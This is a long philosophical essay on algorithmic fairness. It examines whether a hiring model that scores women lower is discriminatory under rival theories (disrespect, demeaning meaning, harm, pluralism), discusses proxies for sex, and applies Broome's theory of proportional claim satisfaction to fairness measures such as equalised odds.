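Sangiuliano's philosophical encyclopedia entry *Discrimination* starts with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. The standard case is an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition, and some of those disputes affect whether the hiring model discriminates.

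An employer who fires a woman because of her sex and keeps the men has disadvantaged her compared with them. But if he fired her for the same reason in a workplace with no men, it would still look like discrimination. One way to explain this is that she is worse off than she would have been as a man. In *Discrimination*, the legal philosopher John Gardner defines discrimination by the discriminator's reasons and denies that anyone else need have fared better. If he is right, people can suffer discrimination even when no actual inequality disadvantages them, which is one reason to distinguish discrimination from inequality.

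The phrase "because of" is harder to interpret. On one reading, an employer disadvantages someone because of a trait when the trait is among his reasons. He need not be hostile. An employer who turns down women of a certain age because he expects them to take maternity leave is acting on their sex, even if he only wants a fully staffed office. On this reading, the software company did not discriminate against women, because nobody there was thinking about sex. On the other reading, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage, whether or not anyone had the trait in mind. This covers unconscious bias and indirect discrimination. It probably covers the hiring model too, since being a woman helps to explain why an applicant's CV contains the things the model marks down.

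Benjamin Eidelson, who wrote one of the main books on the subject, thinks the second reading covers far too much. Under it, a state that fails to increase funding for middle schools would be discriminating, because children from marginalised groups suffer most. He therefore uses the word only for cases in which the trait is among someone's reasons for acting. What lawyers call indirect discrimination is then not discrimination, although there may be good reasons to ban it, because the ban opens up jobs to groups that society has kept down.

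The generic definition is descriptive, but calling something discriminatory usually raises a suspicion of wrongdoing. Lippert-Rasmussen tries to capture this by adding that the act must belong to a widespread pattern that makes such acts harmful or disrespectful. Meeting his definition is then "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

Philosophers test moral theories of discrimination against ordinary intuitions, which experimenters have begun to study. Sangiuliano cites work by Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues on the ordinary concept of discrimination, and by Albertsen and colleagues on whether harm or disrespect makes discrimination wrong. Such experiments are good evidence of what people mean by "discrimination" but weaker evidence of what is actually wrong, partly because, as some philosophers argue, decades of anti-discrimination law may have shaped the intuitions they measure.

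### What might be wrong with the hiring model

Larry Alexander originally held that discrimination is wrong when it comes from a false belief that the victim is worth less than other people. A statistical model has no such belief, and neither does anyone at the company, so on this account the rejected women have no grounds for complaint.

On Eidelson's wider account, respecting people as equals requires making an effort to find out their interests and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Failing to do so is disrespectful even without hostility. The model cannot deliberate about anyone's interests, but the people who commissioned it could. Perhaps they checked it carefully for errors that would cost the company money but never checked how it affected women. Sophia Moreau has argued that indirect discrimination is wrong for this sort of reason, as a form of negligence. Binns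 mentions negligent data scientists but treats them as a special case. Ten years after the COMPAS dispute, employers have little excuse for never checking how their models affect different groups, and negligence may be the usual case.

The account is limited because the women can receive the same low scores even when the company has disrespected nobody. This happens if the company looked for a better model, gave women's interests their full weight and found none.

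The strongest evidence for a disrespect account comes from a case without harm. A man fires a woman out of sexism but hides his motive, and nobody ever discovers it. She soon finds a better-paid job, and women in general are no worse off. Many people still think he wronged her. T. M. Scanlon holds that an agent's reasons generally make no difference to whether an act is permissible. For example, someone who rescues a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward still acts permissibly. Discrimination is an exception, because an employer who may dismiss people for all sorts of reasons may not dismiss a woman for being a woman. The hiring model does harm without a sexist motive, so intuitions about harmless sexism are little help in judging it.

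The demand to be treated as an individual may also be more defensible than Binns allowed. He relied on Schauer's point that any test generalises. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen also argue that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences, as it may at airport checks. Eidelson's version avoids at least the first objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, decision-makers may use generalisations, even about race and sex, provided they also pay attention to how a person's own choices set them apart from the group.

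An applicant from a women's college might have spent five years maintaining a program that thousands of people use. If the model uses only her degree and her college, it leaves out what she has done with her life, and she has a complaint under Eidelson's condition. A model that also used information about her work might meet the condition. A man could make the same complaint about the same model, so it is not obviously about equality.

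Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, that is, when it expresses that they have lower moral worth. Whether it does so depends on history and power. Firing someone for being a woman is demeaning because employers have long used sex to shut women out of work. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be absurd, but it would not express the same thing. Hellman also holds that a person can demean only someone they have power over. Moreau disputes this condition because a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group.

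The company has power over its applicants, and Hellman's account does not require anyone to intend the demeaning message. Whether the scoring demeans women depends largely on how the model reaches its scores. If it penalises women's colleges, an observer could reasonably interpret this as treating women as unfit for engineering. If it penalises gaps in employment, the message is less clear, even if the women's scores are just as low. Another difficulty for the account is that applicants see only a rejection letter. Hellman could reply that an act can demean someone who never finds out about it, much as an insult in an unopened letter is still an insult.

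Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters in itself. A tourist who does not know the language might utter a slur by accident. If it hurts nobody and he could not have known better, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. If it does hurt someone, or he should have known better, the harm or the carelessness seems to explain the wrong without reference to the slur's meaning. Andrea Sangiovanni answers that some harms exist only because of what an act means. Because sex-based decisions carry a stigma, a woman whose employer holds her sex against her loses a kind of recognition that people need to value who they are.

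On harm accounts, discrimination can be wrong whatever the decision-maker's mental state and whatever message the decision sends. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. The hiring model harms any woman who would have done well in the job but does not get it. The harm in each case may be modest, but similar decisions across a society add up to a lasting disadvantage for women.

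A standard objection is that each decision adds so little to the total harm that no individual can be responsible for it. This is more persuasive for a prejudiced manager, who affects the few people he interviews, than for software that hundreds of employers might buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that scale can matter even when the feature that counts against someone is completely arbitrary. One lender that rejects people because of a quirk in its data is not a serious moral problem, but if every lender uses the same model, the people it rejects cannot borrow at all.

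The harm theorist has to choose a baseline. Suppose managers hired on instinct before the model was introduced, and chose even fewer women. The model has then made women better off, although a more carefully tested model would have done more for them. Whether it harms women depends on whether it should be compared with the managers or with the better-tested model, and the meaning of "harm" does not determine which comparison is right.

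Moreau's own theory is pluralist. In *A Question of Inequality*, the first chapter of her book on discrimination, she points out that harassment and unprovoked violence are wrong whoever the victim is, so we can condemn them without the idea of discrimination. She identifies three wrongs for which we do need the idea. Discrimination can help to keep a social group subordinate, with less power than others and less chance of being heard. It can deny people "deliberative freedom". It can also deny them access to a basic good, meaning something they need in order to be, and to be seen as, full participants in their society.

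All three could apply to the hiring model. According to Moreau, subordination works partly through practices that look neutral but suit the dominant group. Late-night work is one such practice, and the company turned it into a standard for judging new applicants by counting anyone who left within three years as a failure. Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* defines deliberative freedom as the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks. If an 18-year-old turns down a place at a women's college because she has heard how hiring software works, she has lost some of that freedom. Whether the model denies anyone a basic good probably depends on how many other employers use it.

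Sangiovanni doubts that this list contains three separate wrongs, arguing in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that deliberative freedom is not a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. The student's case suggests why. A trait weighs on every decision only if people hold it against her in many parts of life, which is close to saying that she belongs to a subordinate group.

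### Does the elimination argument survive?

For Binns's argument to work as an elimination, no other account of wrongful discrimination should fit the hiring model. Several do.

| Account | When it finds a wrong in the hiring model | Whether the wrong concerns equality |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | The company neglected women's interests | Yes, equal moral status |
| Failure to see the individual (Eidelson) | The model leaves out what applicants have chosen to do | Not directly |
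| Demeaning message (Hellman) | The model penalises signs of being a woman | Yes, equal moral worth |
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Women lose jobs they would otherwise have got | Not necessarily, though harm to the badly off counts for more |
| Several wrongs (Moreau) | The model reinforces women's lower standing or burdens their choices | Yes, equal standing in society |

The argument therefore does not work as an argument by elimination. Binns cites the books in which Hellman and Lippert-Rasmussen set out their accounts, but he uses Hellman's for a point about airport checks and Lippert-Rasmussen's mainly for points about generalisation and racial profiling.

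His conclusion is more plausible than his argument for it. Three of the five accounts appeal to people's equality in some way. Moreau, in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, explicitly presents all the wrongs she identifies as ways of failing to treat some people as the equals of others. Someone who starts with discrimination and follows Moreau or Hellman will arrive at egalitarianism after all.

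The egalitarianism in these accounts concerns equal moral status, which does not imply an equal share of anything. A company could respect men and women as equals while hiring them at different rates. These accounts therefore support relational egalitarianism much more than the view that fairness is a matter of distribution.

Two versions of the hiring model could select exactly the same people, one by penalising women's colleges and the other by penalising gaps in employment. Fairness measures that use only rates would give both versions the same result, but on Hellman's account, one may be demeaning and the other not. If she is right about what makes discrimination wrong, no measure that uses only outcomes can detect that wrong.

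The harm account is the more serious rival to Binns's view because it doesn't depend on equality. A harm theorist can condemn the model because capable women lose their jobs through it, without caring about the gap between women and men. Giving priority to the badly off doesn't make the account egalitarian, since that priority depends on how badly off people are, not on how they compare with others. Lippert-Rasmussen is closer to the egalitarians than a harm theorist has to be, because he is concerned with lasting patterns of group disadvantage.

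### Holmes and Segall on equality

Holmes largely denies that anti-discrimination has anything to do with equality, a question Binns avoided. In *What's so Bad about Discrimination?*, Segall (2012) argues that discrimination is bad as such because it undermines equality of opportunity, and that accounts based on intent, prejudice, respect or desert fail to explain why it is bad.

Segall distinguishes harm from disadvantage and thinks discrimination is a matter of disadvantage. A progressive tax, for example, may harm the very rich without disadvantaging them relative to others. His account fits the hiring model well. A woman who would have stayed at the company for a decade has a smaller chance of getting the job than a man who would have done the same, which is an inequality of opportunity whether or not anyone intended it.

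Cases in which opportunities seem to stay equal trouble him. Moreau describes a town with equal numbers of restaurants that each refuse a different group, one turning away Jews, another Muslims and so on. Everyone has the same number of places to eat, and everyone suffers discrimination. Segall discusses a real example, *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to everyone rather than let black and white residents swim together, which left black residents with no less access to a public pool than white residents. The Supreme Court allowed the closure because it applied to all citizens.

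In a similar example from Hellman, a headmaster orders black pupils to sit on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other. Segall agrees that this is offensive, and observes that separating pupils by eye colour would merely be odd. An egalitarian who shares his view could say that the order is offensive but not discriminatory, or that segregation damages black pupils' opportunities in the long run. An egalitarian who gives the first answer accepts the kind of wrong that Hellman describes, and differs only in not calling it discrimination. The second answer makes the wrong depend on later effects, but the order seems wrong even if there are none.

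Holmes asks what justifies a body of law, while Segall asks what is morally bad about a practice. Sangiuliano recommends keeping these questions separate, since public policy goals may justify a law even if it does not match ordinary morality.

Gardner endorses Holmes's objections to the equality reading, but in an earlier article he treated direct discrimination as a matter of harm and indirect discrimination as a matter of distributive justice or equal opportunity. This division fits the cases fairly well. The restaurants and the pools are objectionable because of the reason behind them, which equality of opportunity has trouble explaining. The hiring model has no objectionable reason behind it, only unequal results. So even if Holmes is right about the standard cases, Segall may be right about most of the algorithms that worry people.

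### Acting on sex without a label for sex

Gardner also argues that a decision-maker must sometimes disregard a valid reason for disadvantaging a person. He thinks societies and their laws have some choice over which reasons to exclude in this way. In the company's records, sex does predict who stays for three years, but if sex is an excluded reason, the company must not use this information.

Deleting the column that records sex achieves only fairness through unawareness. Some of the remaining features are *proxies*, which stand in for the protected attribute, and a ban on using that attribute may have to cover them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out four accounts of what makes one trait a proxy for another, and they differ on whether attending a women's college is a proxy for sex.

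On the simplest account, a proxy is a trait that correlates strongly with the protected attribute. Suppose that 40 of the 400 women in the records went to one of the five colleges. Everyone who went there is a woman, so the correlation is perfect from college to sex, but it is weak from sex to college because 90% of the women went elsewhere. A theory of proxies needs a rule for which direction counts. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a preference for military veterans in state jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but non-veterans included many men as well as women, which was partly why the Court denied that the preference was a proxy for sex.

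Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen consider a trait that matches group membership perfectly in both directions, as height would match sex if every woman were shorter than every man. A rule based on height would then sort people exactly as a rule based on sex would, without mentioning sex. They conclude that using such a trait is neither direct nor indirect discrimination and needs its own category.

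Another account looks at why the trait is useful. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz treat a trait as a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. With Y = 1 for someone who stayed three years, the condition is roughly that, once a person's sex is known, the college adds nothing:

Pr(Y = 1 | college, sex) = Pr(Y = 1 | sex)

Suppose that 16 of the 40 graduates of women's colleges stayed, which is 40%, the same rate as for women in general. Among the other 960 engineers, 504 stayed, or 52.5%, because most of them are men. In a model without access to sex, having attended one of these colleges will therefore predict a chance of staying that is 12.5 percentage points lower. All of that difference comes from sex. This account explains why a ban on using sex should extend to the colleges, since otherwise the company could use them to get much of the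 forbidden information.

The account's weakness is the word "only". If the graduates had stayed at a rate of 38%, the colleges would carry a little information of their own and would no longer strictly count as proxies. The best-known example is the use of postcodes in lending. Postcodes correlate with race, but also with wealth and income, which affect whether people of any race repay loans. On this account a postcode is not a proxy for race, although many people feel it must be.

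Hellman's solution is to count a trait as a proxy if the correlation results from past injustice against the protected group. Postcodes qualify because housing discrimination is part of the reason black and white Americans live in different places. The women's colleges may also qualify, since many opened when other colleges refused to admit women. Gabbrielle Johnson goes further and argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected attribute at all.

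On the remaining account, a trait is a proxy only when someone uses it deliberately to select for or against a group. The Supreme Court also relied on intention in *Feeney*, where it found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the preference to keep women out. The same reasoning would clear the software company. It might also condemn some people who are trying to help. A university that favours applicants from certain neighbourhoods to admit more black students is deliberately using neighbourhood to select by race, and American legal scholars disagree about whether that is permissible. A possible answer is that only an intention to harm the group counts.

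Probably no single one of these accounts is correct for every purpose. Someone who thinks, as Eidelson does, that discrimination depends on the discriminator's reasons will look for intention. Someone who wants an effective ban on using sex in decisions will care about information, and someone who objects to carrying old injustices forward will care about history. Disputes about proxies are therefore often disputes about why discrimination is wrong, which more statistics will not settle.

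### Is a mathematics degree part of sex?

All four accounts assume that sex and having a mathematics degree are separate things. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann question this, arguing that algorithms make decisions on the basis of race and sex even when the data contain no such labels, because other features partly make up what race and sex are. They call mathematics a "male-y thing". People steer boys towards it and girls away from it, and being likely to study it is part of being a man in such a society. If so, a model that gives credit for a mathematics degree is already taking account of sex.

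Their argument depends on the view that sex and race are social categories, made up at least partly of how a society treats people. This view is a problem for counterfactual fairness and for any other test that involves imagining that a person's sex were different. A causal model can represent studying mathematics as a *result* of being a man, but if it is *part* of being a man, it is unclear what the model should change and what it should hold fixed.

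Hu has since made a related point about the legal test of whether a person would have suffered the disadvantage "but for" their sex. A man fires a woman because she refuses his sexual advances. Whether he would still have fired her if she had been a man depends on what we imagine about his attraction to her. Her sex made no difference if he would have been just as attracted, but it did if he would have felt no attraction. To choose which case to imagine, we have to decide whether firing someone over a refused advance counts as treating her badly because of her sex, which is what the test was supposed to tell us.

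Naftali Weinberger replies that causal tests can still work if they focus on the *signals* of race and sex. An employer reading a CV doesn't observe the applicant's sex directly, but responds to things like a first name or the name of a college. A researcher can change these without imagining the applicant's whole life as a man. In the hiring example, someone could replace the women's college on a CV with a mixed college of the same standing and see whether the score rises, and this experiment makes sense whatever sex turns out to be.

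The reply justifies much practical testing, but it does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. A tester still has to decide which lines of the CV are signals of sex and which are qualifications. The college looks like a signal. The mathematics degree could be either, and deleting it removes something that may well matter for writing software. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view also has an awkward consequence. If using mathematics degrees amounts to using sex, then much ordinary hiring is based on sex, and much of that hiring is presumably acceptable. Critics of the hiring model would then have to explain which uses of sex are wrong, and for that they would again need the accounts of disrespect, meaning and harm.

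On a strong version of the social view, we can learn nothing about fairness between real social groups from statistical parity between groups in a dataset, because a label in the data is not the same thing as race or sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a more modest version, on which anyone who declares an algorithm fair has to state and defend the understanding of race or sex behind that judgment. The modest version is easier to accept, because a gap between men's and women's scores is still worth knowing about even if "sex" in the data is a crude label.

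### Is "fair" just another word for "not discriminatory"?

Castro and colleagues report that people in the field use "fair" to mean roughly "not wrongfully discriminatory". If that is what the word means, the accounts of discrimination above are also accounts of fairness, and "fairness" refers to nothing else.

Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli found the same assumption in the literature on medical algorithms. *Beyond Bias and Discrimination* (Tiribelli 2023) summarises their finding that researchers in that area mostly equate fairness with non-discrimination and non-discrimination with the absence of bias. These researchers try to remove bias from the model's design, its training data, and its interactions with clinicians and patients. One common remedy is to delete information about protected groups, which is controversial in medicine because a patient's sex or ethnicity can be crucial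 to an accurate prediction.

Giovanola and Tiribelli think that discrimination is one obstacle to fairness among others. On their account, fairness rests on respect for persons and has three components. Two come from Rawls: fair equality of opportunity, and the "difference principle", which gives special weight to the position of the least advantaged. The third, which they take from the philosopher Rainer Forst, is an equal right to justification. Under this right, patients are entitled to know how an algorithm has profiled them and on what information, and to have support if they want to contest the result. A hospital that gave no patient an explanation of its algorithm's decisions would violate this right without discriminating against anyone.

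A sceptic could accept that the hospital is acting badly but deny that the problem is unfairness. Giovanola and Tiribelli widen the concept of fairness by adding principles that Rawls and Forst proposed as parts of *justice*, and someone who wants to keep fairness narrow can treat them as principles of justice only.

Nepotism is a better counterexample because it does not depend on any theory. An employer who gives a job to his nephew treats the other applicants unfairly. They lose out because they are not his relatives, but Lippert-Rasmussen and others deny that this is discrimination because the trait is not socially salient. A socially salient trait affects how people treat each other in many areas of life, whereas not being related to this employer matters only when applying to him. Unless "discrimination" covers every arbitrary preference, some decisions are unfair but not discriminatory.

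The restaurants may show that the reverse is also possible. Each owner wrongs the people he turns away, but it is not obvious that the town as a whole treats anyone unfairly, since everyone has the same choice of places to eat. Each refusal might still be unfair by itself, but only in a sense of "unfair" that does not depend on who ends up with less.

Nepotism does not undermine Binns's view, because a rejected applicant can make the egalitarian complaint that the job was not open to everyone on equal terms. The hospital case is harder for him because the hospital treats every patient alike, so if its silence is unfair, the unfairness cannot be a difference in how it treats patients. He could point to the unequal power between the hospital and its patients, as Giovanola and Tiribelli do when they say that the right to justification also concerns who decides what. A relational egalitarian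 can object to that inequality, but none of the usual fairness measures would detect it, because they only compare groups of patients with each other.

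## Fairness as the satisfaction of claims in proportion

Someone who is not an egalitarian can also explain why it is unfair for an employer to hire his nephew. The philosopher John Broome thinks that fairness is one definite value: "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Being the employer's nephew gives nobody a claim to the job, so the employer has chosen someone with no claim over people who had one. If Broome is right, people who argue about fairness are all arguing about the same thing, and the disagreement over fairness measures must come from something other than the meaning of the word.

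### What a claim is

A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone a good, based on a duty owed to that person. Needs, property rights and debts of gratitude can all ground claims, but not every need does. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the example of a cook who needs an onion for dinner, though very few people, if any, owe him one.

Many reasons for giving people things are not claims. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, imagines a parent who wins a laptop in a raffle. The son would enjoy playing games on it. The daughter, who is studying programming, could use it to write a game that her brother would enjoy too. Giving it to the daughter would do more good, but the parent does not owe it to her. Claims also differ from rights, if a right settles by itself what others must do. A traveller lost in the desert who bought the last bottle of water has a right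 to it, and his companion may not simply take it. A claim has less force, because other reasons can outweigh it.

Broome's own example is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it. One candidate has a talent that makes her more likely to carry it out well, though no more likely to survive. Her talent is a reason to send her. But she has as strong a claim as anyone to stay behind, and Broome finds it very plausible that fairness requires holding a lottery rather than sending her outright. If enough depends on the mission, it may be right to send her anyway, even though doing so is unfair.

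### Dividing money and allocating a kidney

The principle is easiest to apply to goods that people can divide. In an example from Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are for different amounts but equally strong, since he promised to repay both men. Write r for what a person receives, c for the amount of the claim and w for its strength. Proportional satisfaction then requires

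r / c = k × w

with the same k for everyone. Paying Abram 10 and Benvolio 30 satisfies each claim by half. Strengths differ in another of their examples, in which Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three. Each has a claim to the 20 that the project is worth, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15. (Broome warns against taking "proportion" too precisely.)

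The equation has many solutions. Romeo could pay 5 and 15, or pay nothing and keep the 40, and each creditor would still get the same proportion of what he owes them. Broome counts all of these as perfectly fair, because fairness concerns only how far one person's claim is satisfied compared with another's. He thinks people ought to satisfy claims, but he treats this as a separate requirement, so Romeo's reason for paying out the full 40 does not come from fairness.

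A kidney cannot be divided. If two patients have equally strong claims to the only one available, the hospital has three options.

| What the hospital does | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? | Satisfies a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the kidney to one patient outright | No | No | Yes |
| Holds a lottery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the kidney to nobody | Yes | Yes | No |

Giving the kidney to nobody is the only perfectly fair option, but it is plainly wrong because the kidney could save a life, and that good outweighs fairness here. A lottery is the next fairest option, since it treats the patients equally only until the draw.

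Broome writes that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". According to Piller, many commentators take this to mean that the loser's chance was a substitute for the kidney, and they object that a chance does nothing to satisfy a claim. On Piller's reading, the lottery leaves the loser's claim unsatisfied but partly satisfies the requirement of fairness. Piller regards this explanation of lotteries as the main argument for the theory. A utilitarian who expects the same benefit whichever patient gets the kidney has no reason to prefer a lottery, though most people would want one.

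### The measures as rival views about claims

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm applies Broome's theory to measures that compare how well a system performs for different groups, such as equalised odds and predictive parity. An imperfect system cannot satisfy every claim but, like the hospital, it might give people with equal claims equal chances. Holm argues that the measures rest on the same idea of fairness but on different views of what grounds a claim.

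Under equalised odds, a claim rests on what a person is really like. Defendants who will not reoffend all have an equal claim to release, so the black and white defendants among them should have the same chance of it. Castro and Loi explain in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that under predictive parity a claim rests on the prediction, so people the system classifies alike have equal claims. On this reading, ProPublica and Northpointe meant the same thing by "fair" but disagreed about which defendants had equal claims to release. Demographic parity could also fit the scheme where everyone has an equal claim whatever they are like, as perhaps all the children in a city have to a kindergarten place.

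Holm thinks that claims rest on outcomes, which favours measures like equalised odds. It is harder to see how a computer's prediction about a defendant could give her a claim to acquittal than how her innocence could. The aptitude test with 450 applicants raises a further difficulty for predictive parity. All 250 applicants classified as qualified were selected, so equal positive predictive values cannot be a way of equalising their chances of selection. They equalise the chance that a favourable classification was correct, but the 25 unqualified applicants who were selected have no complaint about the error in their favour.

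This account applies to hiring only if applicants have claims to jobs, and it is not obvious that they do. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, suggests that an employer who publishes selection criteria publicly commits to hiring someone who meets them, which gives people who meet them a claim. A qualified person may also have a claim against employers as a group, so that some employer owes her a job even though no particular employer does.

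On Holm's reading, researchers can have the same thing in mind even when they propose incompatible formulas for fairness, so the incompatibility does not support the placeholder view. Similarly, two executors can agree that each heir should get what the will provides and disagree about which will is valid. The literature reviews found that researchers rarely define their terms, but this does not settle whether they share a concept of fairness, because people can share a concept without being able to define it.

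The variety that Binns noticed remains, however. Broome has no general theory of claims, and Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), calls "claims" a placeholder for any reasons grounded in duties owed to the candidate. Binns's questions become questions about claims, such as whether growing up in a high-crime neighbourhood can weaken a defendant's claim to release, or why talent strengthens a claim to a job but not to a vote. Choosing a measure takes as much work as before, but the kind of disagreement changes. Two researchers with different formulas may each be right about the concern they have in mind if "fairness" stands for several concerns, but if they disagree about what gives a defendant a claim to bail, at least one of them is wrong.

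### Nobody's chance was 82%

Holm assumes that someone who cannot satisfy claims in proportion acts fairly by giving equal claimants equal chances. Holm also assumes that the measures, applied to the right people, ensure equal chances. Castro and Loi deny the second assumption, because a group's rate need not be any individual's chance.

The aptitude test selected 45 of the 55 qualified majority applicants, or 82%. If the test is deterministic, as many such systems are for practical purposes, the same answers always produce the same result. So once the applicants had handed in their answers, 45 had a 100% chance of selection and ten had a 0% chance, and none had an 82% chance. Raising the rate to the minority's 95% would move seven of the ten from 0% to 100% and leave the other three at 0%.

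Adding a real lottery does not solve the problem. The random adjustment that Hardt and colleagues describe gives both groups a true positive rate of 84%. But the 245 qualified applicants, who have equal claims under equalised odds, face four different chances of selection once the test has sorted them.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, passed the test | 180 | About 89% |
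| Minority, failed the test | 10 | 0 |
| Majority, passed the test | 45 | 100% |
| Majority, failed the test | 10 | About 11% |

Castro and Loi also point out that groups overlap. In a pool of 400 qualified applicants, with 100 each of black men, black women, white men and white women, a system might select 90% of the black men and white women but 50% of the black women and white men. Its selection rate would be 70% for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants. The system would satisfy parity by race and by sex while selecting black women at a much lower rate than black men.

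Castro and Loi leave open the possibility that the rates describe the chances of "statistical individuals". The qualified majority applicant in general, like the average American, might have an 82% chance even if no actual applicant does. But a claim rests on a duty owed to a particular person, so a statistical individual cannot have a claim.

The objection may prove too much. If the whole world is deterministic, a coin toss also has only one possible result, and whoever lost the kidney lottery never had a chance of getting the kidney. Broome's best example would then fail along with Holm's application of it.

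### Asking why someone lost

Castro thinks a lottery can be fair in a deterministic world if nobody loses for the wrong reason. Suppose the winner of a kidney lottery turns out to have friends at the hospital. The losers are right to be suspicious if having friends there would have made them win. If they would have lost even with friends there, the draw was not biased towards people with friends at the hospital.

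Castro applies the same test to predictions. Friendship should not influence the draw because it gives no one a claim to a kidney, and race and sex usually give no one a claim to bail or a job. A system treats equal claims alike if its predictions would stay the same had someone's irrelevant attributes been different. Castro uses counterfactual fairness to check this. In an example about law-school admissions, Castro asks whether a qualified majority applicant who failed the aptitude test would have passed had she been a member of the minority. Protected attributes have no special status on this account. Race could matter to a claim in some settings, and being the employer's nephew is as irrelevant to most jobs as race is.

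Castro's other objection to Holm is that claims differ in strength. If officials used COMPAS to hand out vouchers for therapy, people who were going to commit many crimes might need the help more than people who were going to commit one. Equalised odds puts them all in the same category. Lowering the false negative rate for people with stronger claims would not solve this, because a better rate for a group does not give each of its members a better chance.

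He solves this by looking at how easily things could have gone differently. If people with stronger claims hold two raffle tickets and everyone else holds one, those with two would win in more of the ways the draw could easily have gone, even if the actual result was inevitable. He then imagines a law school that could choose students either by their two best scores from three attempts at a test or by their parents' education, with the same error rates. The test is fairer because a strong applicant it misjudged through bad luck could easily have got in, whereas an applicant misjudged by the other method would have needed parents with a different education.

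Vredenburgh criticises cut-offs because people's claims differ in strength. A lender that requires a credit score of 620 rejects everyone who scores 619, including people who are just as creditworthy as some of those it accepts. On Vredenburgh's account, a cut-off is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. Otherwise, fairness gives a reason to hold a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, though efficiency may outweigh that reason. The complaint is stronger when every lender uses the same model, as in Creel and Hellman's example.

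Many philosophers think the strongest claim should always be satisfied. Brad Hooker imagines that one patient needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, and he sees no unfairness in denying the man even a one-in-a-thousand chance. Piller replies that Broome can agree. A weighted lottery is a fair procedure, but its result is very unfair if someone with a much weaker claim wins. It may therefore be fairer to satisfy the stronger claim outright when the claims are weighted 90 to 10, whereas at 51 to 49, giving the weaker claimant no chance seems worse than the risk that he wins. That would support Vredenburgh's view about borrowers near the cut-off and Hooker's about borrowers far below it.

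Castro's repair makes the theory harder to apply. Anyone with a table of results could check Holm's version, but nobody can directly observe whether race influenced a prediction. Unequal error rates become evidence that it did, but equal rates don't rule it out. Investigating further requires a causal model, which raises Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about imagining a person's sex changed. Castro's version also requires a theory of which attributes ground claims, which Broome does not provide. The repaired theory is close to a ban on discrimination, since the loser's complaint is now that she was denied the good because of an irrelevant trait. It is still broader than most such bans because it also covers nepotism.

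### Doubts about Broome's theory

A father takes one daughter to the zoo and leaves her younger sister at home. He owed neither of them a trip. The younger daughter has a complaint against him, but the neighbour's daughter, whom he also didn't take, has none. *On Fairness and Claims* (2012) discusses a case of this kind as a problem for Broome. The younger daughter seems to have a claim only because her sister went, so the claim comes from fairness or equality. Broome's principle compares how well people's existing claims are satisfied, so it cannot explain where this one came from. The paper also argues that Broome's theory implausibly implies that nobody could have a claim to fair treatment and that unfair treatment would wrong no one.

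Wu raises a similar problem. Someone with two lottery tickets to give away may give both to Oxfam, and the charity Care cannot complain of unfairness. But a doctor with one pill and two equally sick patients may not simply pick one of them. Wu attributes the difference to the doctor's role, which includes treating patients fairly, whereas donors have no such duty to charities. If so, a patient's claim to an equal chance may come from the doctor's role rather than the patient's need. Whether a model's errors are unfair would then depend partly on who uses the model and what they owe the people it evaluates, and no fairness measure includes these facts.

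Another objection is that Broome's theory lets Romeo keep his 40 and still be perfectly fair. Hooker thinks that a debtor who burns his money instead of repaying two people treats both of them unfairly, even if he treats them equally. Wintein and Heilmann build this into their own theory. They call a claim "absolute" if it requires full satisfaction whatever claims others have, as a debt does. On their theory, fairness requires Romeo to satisfy such claims as far as he can, even if this conflicts with proportion, so he must pay out all 40. The difference matters for algorithms, because an employer who rejected all 450 applicants would satisfy equalised odds. This would be perfectly fair on Broome's theory, but Wintein and Heilmann could call it unfair if the qualified applicants have absolute claims.

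Piller defends Broome with the case of a lecturer who marks essays by rolling dice. Every student has grounds for complaint. But if the lecturer marks one essay properly and gives it a poor mark, that student can also complain that she missed the chance of a lucky roll that the others had. Broome uses "fairness" for comparative complaints like hers. Piller also retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the Columbia University protests of 1968. He reportedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten. Piller accepts that ordinary usage also allows calling the lecturer's marking unfair to everyone, so this dispute is partly about vocabulary.

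### Is the theory already egalitarian?

Broome's theory gives equality a great deal of weight, since it implies that letting two patients die is fairer than saving one of them. Piller describes fairness as relational, like equality, and reduces Broome's core idea to treating equal claims equally. If this is enough to make the theory egalitarian, it belongs to the family of concerns Binns has in mind, and Broome and Binns disagree only about whether fairness is one concern or several.

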